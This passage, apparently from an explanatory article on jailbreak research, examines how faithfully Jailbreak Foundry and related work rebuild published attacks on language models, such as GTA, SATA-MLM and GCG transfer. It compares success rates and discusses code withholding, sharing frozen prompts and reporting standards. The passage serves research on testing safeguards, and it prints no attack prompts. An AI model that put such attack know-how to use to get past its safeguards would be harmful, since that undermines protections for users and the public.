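Judges also differed between the groups. For three of the eight attacks rebuilt from text, the original papers had used human judges, and Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o instead. This doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, because the average gap without those three is −5.5 points.

A better test is to rebuild the same attack both ways. Fang and colleagues did this for five attacks:

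| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt from text | Rebuilt with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% |
| Average, as reported | 77.0% | 66.5% | 86.3% |

Most of the text-only rates are the main result minus the reported benefit of the code, so the column averages differ slightly from the reported figures in the last row.

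The official code helped most with GTA, whose original program has 2,559 lines, and least with EquaCode and ABJ. EquaCode mostly fills in a template, so its paper can contain nearly everything a tester needs. Fang and colleagues conclude that code mainly settles small practical choices and doesn't add new ideas to the attack.

Using the code raised the success rate of all five attacks, but for every attack except GTA, the version built from text alone appears to have come closer to the published rate. The choice of attacks may exaggerate this pattern, because Fang and colleagues picked some of them for exceeding their published rates by the most.

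### Why a higher rate is also a failed reproduction

A rebuilt attack that scores well above the published rate probably differs from the original or runs under easier conditions. SATA-MLM, for example, rose from a published 68% to 88% when rebuilt. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase to improvements they made to the attack, namely stronger retries and a more consistent choice of which word in the request to hide.

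This is a problem when the rebuilt version serves as a baseline. Suppose a new attack succeeds on 80% of the same requests. That is 12 points above the published rate for SATA-MLM and 8 points below the rebuilt version's rate. Neither difference shows how the new attack would compare with the original program on the current target.

A high success rate can also hide a mistake in the rebuilt attack. If a tester leaves out a step that was worth 10 points but uses a more lenient judge that adds 15, the rebuilt attack will score 5 points above the published rate. The tester might conclude that the rebuild worked and never look for the missing step.

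Someone who only wants to find weaknesses in a model may reasonably prefer the stronger version. They should give it a different name so that readers don't mistake its success rate for the original attack's.

### How much the 30 rebuilt attacks prove

When an attack that Fang and colleagues had rebuilt scored more than 10 points below its published rate, another agent looked for the cause and revised the program once. They kept the revision as long as the success rate didn't fall. Four attacks scored more than 10 points above their published rates, but the procedure had no equivalent correction for them.

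The revisions moved the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 points to −7.6. Without them, the average for all 30 would have been roughly −1.5 instead of +0.26. The published rates also determined which programs were re-examined, so the final agreement with those rates is weaker evidence than it would be if the procedure had not used them.

The check is also less sensitive when success rates are high, because quite different programs could all score close to the maximum. Half of the 30 published rates are above 90%. Fang and colleagues recognise this problem, and they compared four of the programs with the official code on eight points, such as prompts, settings and order of steps. All four passed, including ReNeLLM, whose success rate was still 13.5 points above the published one. According to the audit, the rebuilt version of ReNeLLM used a fixed temperature, while the original picked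 a new one for each call, but it's unclear whether this caused the difference.

This comparison needs official code, so nobody could make it for the eight attacks rebuilt from text alone. For those attacks, the success rate is the main evidence that the program is correct.

Small gaps may also be due to chance. Seventeen of the 30 rebuilt rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be in tests of 50 requests. If two independent tests of that size measured an attack with a true success rate of 85%, their results would differ by about 5.7 points on average. A gap of a few points is therefore weak evidence of whether a rebuilt attack is faithful.

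The targets were all closed models, and the results give names such as "GPT-4o" without a date. Some of the gaps could come from changes in the service between the original test and the new one. ISA scored 16 points below its published rate even though the program's logic matched the official code. Fang and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from differences in message format, reply length and the provider's behaviour.

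Jailbreak Foundry's main limitation for transfer testing is that it doesn't cover attacks that need gradients or a model's internal probabilities. This excludes GCG and similar searches, which produce many of the prompts in transfer tests. Anyone rebuilding one of these attacks would also have to match the source model's version, numerical precision and message format. Wang and colleagues rebuilt attacks of this kind, but they ran them directly on open models and didn't measure transfer.

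Even a perfect copy of an unreleased attack could give a transfer rate very different from the published one. GCG's results on GPT-3.5 varied so much between Yang and colleagues' three runs that a single run missing the published rate by 20 points is weak evidence that the copy is wrong.

Rebuilding attacks is still useful because the tester can run them all under the same conditions. Fang and colleagues tested their 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. One attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 and on none to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. Published rates from separate papers couldn't support that comparison. However, each attack kept its own number of attempts, so the results don't show how the attacks would rank if they all had the same number.

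### Rebuilding an attack carefully

When a paper leaves out details of an attack, a tester can try the plausible values of each one to see which details affect the results. Suppose a paper doesn't give the reply length or the number of tries per request, and the tester thinks two values are plausible for each. The tester then runs all four versions of the attack on the source model. The two versions with one try succeed on 30% and 32% of requests, and the two with five tries succeed on 55% and 58%. The number of tries affects the success rate much more than the reply length does, so the tester can ask the authors for that number.

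If the authors don't reply, the tester can send the prompts from all four versions to the target and report the range of success rates. Reporting only the highest rate would give the old attack extra attempts, and reporting only the lowest would make the new attack look better by comparison.

It also helps to decide in advance how far above or below the published result the rebuilt attack can score before it counts as a failure. The best place to check this is an open-weight model that the original paper tested, because the model won't have changed. If the rebuilt attack passes, the tester can use it on a closed model with more confidence.

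### Why authors withhold code

Fang and colleagues rebuilt 26 distinct methods, counting variants of an attack as one, and 19 of them had usable official code. They considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so this share isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field. Code is less often available in research on side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from how a processor behaves. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026) reports that 49.4% of the papers it reviewed provided no code or materials.

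Some of that missing code may just be unfinished. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* found links that had read "TBA" for years, and releases that contained only a demonstration or some of the tools. Jailbreak researchers may also withhold code to give a provider time to fix a weakness, or because they work for a company that sells security testing and prefers to keep its methods private.

The most serious reason for withholding code is misuse. This argument is stronger the more work the code would save an attacker. When a paper already contains the attack's prompts, the code would probably save little, since the language models came close to the published rates from text alone. Withholding code offers more protection for a complicated attack such as GTA, which reached only about half its published rate without it, but such an attack is also harder for other researchers to check.

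Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier by reducing the work needed to run a known attack. In their conference slides, they say its purpose is measurement and that they don't publish operational attack recipes. It is hard to separate measuring attacks from providing recipes when a system turns papers into working attacks, but it also lets researchers test defences against those attacks sooner.

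### Sharing prompts and responses instead

In a transfer test, authors can withhold the attack program and still let others check the result. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a model L₀, a set of requests D₀ and a judge J₀, and produces a set of transformations:

(L₀, D₀, J₀) → {τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_K}.

Each transformation τ turns a plain request P into an attack prompt τ(P). In a transfer test, L₀ is the source model, and the target model receives only τ(P). Anyone who has the frozen prompts can therefore repeat the test on the target without knowing how the prompts were made.

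Sharing saved prompts works less well for attacks that revise their prompts after each reply, because those prompts depend on one target's replies and the attack would have produced different ones for another target.

The more the authors share, the more other researchers can check:

| Shared material | What others can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate only | Whether the figure fits the stated number of requests | Individual results |
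| A label for each request | How far the successes overlap with another attack's | Whether the labels are right |
| The target's responses | The judge's decisions, and how the authors scored blocked or unfinished replies | How the target would respond now |
| Frozen prompts | How well they work on any available model | How well the method works in general |
| Attack code | Fresh prompts, other requests and other source models | New results on a withdrawn target |

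Suppose an old attack has a published success rate of 40% on 100 requests, with a list of refusal phrases as the judge. A new attack succeeds on 28 of the same requests against the current target, with a stricter judge. The old attack looks better on these figures.

The tester first applies the stricter judge to the old responses, and only 22 count as successes. The tester then sends the old prompts to the current target, and 15 succeed. The stricter judge accounts for 18 of the 25 points the old attack lost. Changes in the target, together with ordinary variation in its replies, account for the other seven. Under the same conditions, the new prompts succeed 28% of the time, compared with 15% for the old ones. The tester needs no attack code for this comparison.

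JailbreakBench's public archive supports this kind of check, because it keeps each attack's prompts and responses as well as its labels.

### What the saved files can't show

Other researchers can use shared prompts to measure how well those prompts work, but not how much the method varies from one run to the next. If the authors made a separate prompt for each request, other researchers also can't try the method on new requests.

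Readers can't tell from the prompts alone how the authors chose them. The authors may have tried ten on the target model and kept the best, or removed those that failed on the source model. If they removed the source failures, other researchers could still calculate a conditional transfer rate (the share of prompts that worked on the source that also work on the target), but not an overall one. Authors can prevent these problems by sharing every prompt they made, including the failures, with its result on the source model.

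Re-scoring can't confirm how much computing time the search took, or that the authors used the source model they named. If the source model is open, anyone can run a partial check by sending it the same prompts and comparing the success rate with the reported one.

### The risk of publishing prompts

Finished prompts can be easier to misuse than code. Running GCG takes a graphics processor and some technical skill, but anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot. A universal prompt is especially risky because it is designed to work with many requests. Providers can block published prompts, though small changes to the wording may get around the block.

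Sharing successful responses carries a separate risk because they contain harmful answers, which remain available after the provider has fixed the weakness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends keeping what an audit needs while handling sensitive outputs appropriately. The paper prints all 50 of its requests but no operational harmful responses.

Authors can reduce these risks by giving the sensitive files only to researchers who apply for them. Alternatively, an outside organisation could hold the prompts, run them on new targets and return only the results. Jailbreak Foundry's public leaderboard is similar in some ways. Fang and colleagues say authors can submit an attack, which then goes through the same tests as the others.

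Both arrangements depend on whoever holds the files, who might reject reasonable applications, lose interest or make mistakes that nobody else can see. Authors can at least prove that they haven't altered the files by publishing a cryptographic hash when the paper appears. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would almost certainly change if even one character of the file did.

### The record a reusable result needs

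*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* proposes a minimum record for reproducing a jailbreak result. The researchers don't claim a complete record for their own experiments, which lack repeated full runs and saved histories of each attempt. The version below adds what a transfer test needs, particularly the source model, the frozen prompts and the details of the closed service.

| Item | What to record |
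|---|---|
| Meaning of success | Whether the reply must break a policy, avoid refusing or give useful help, and whether the rate counts responses or requests |
| Requests | The exact text, where it came from, how the authors selected it, and which requests they used in the search |
| Source model | Version, numerical precision, message format and standing instructions |
| Attack settings | Code version, search size, number of steps, random seeds, helper models and stopping rule |
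| Frozen prompts | Every prompt as sent, with its source result and the rule for choosing it |
| Target | Exact model name, test dates, type of account, standing instructions, temperature and reply limit |
| Attempts | Responses per prompt, retries, and separate counts of calls to the target, helper models and judge |
| Responses | Full text, the name of the model that answered, the reason it stopped, and any errors |
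| Plain requests | Results on the same target with both a single attempt and the same number of attempts as the attack |
| Judge | Version, instructions, settings, cut-off, treatment of unreadable verdicts, and any role in the search |
| Human checks | Who labelled the responses, how the authors chose the sample, whether the labellers knew the attack, and how they settled disagreements |
| Individual results | Source and target labels for every request, from every complete run |
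| Restricted files | What the authors withheld and why, who holds it, and how to apply for access |

Few of these items are dangerous to publish, so authors can release most of the settings, counts and labels with the paper and restrict only the prompts, the harmful responses and any code that would make the attack easier to run. If the requests are sensitive, authors can number them so that readers can match results between attacks without seeing the text.
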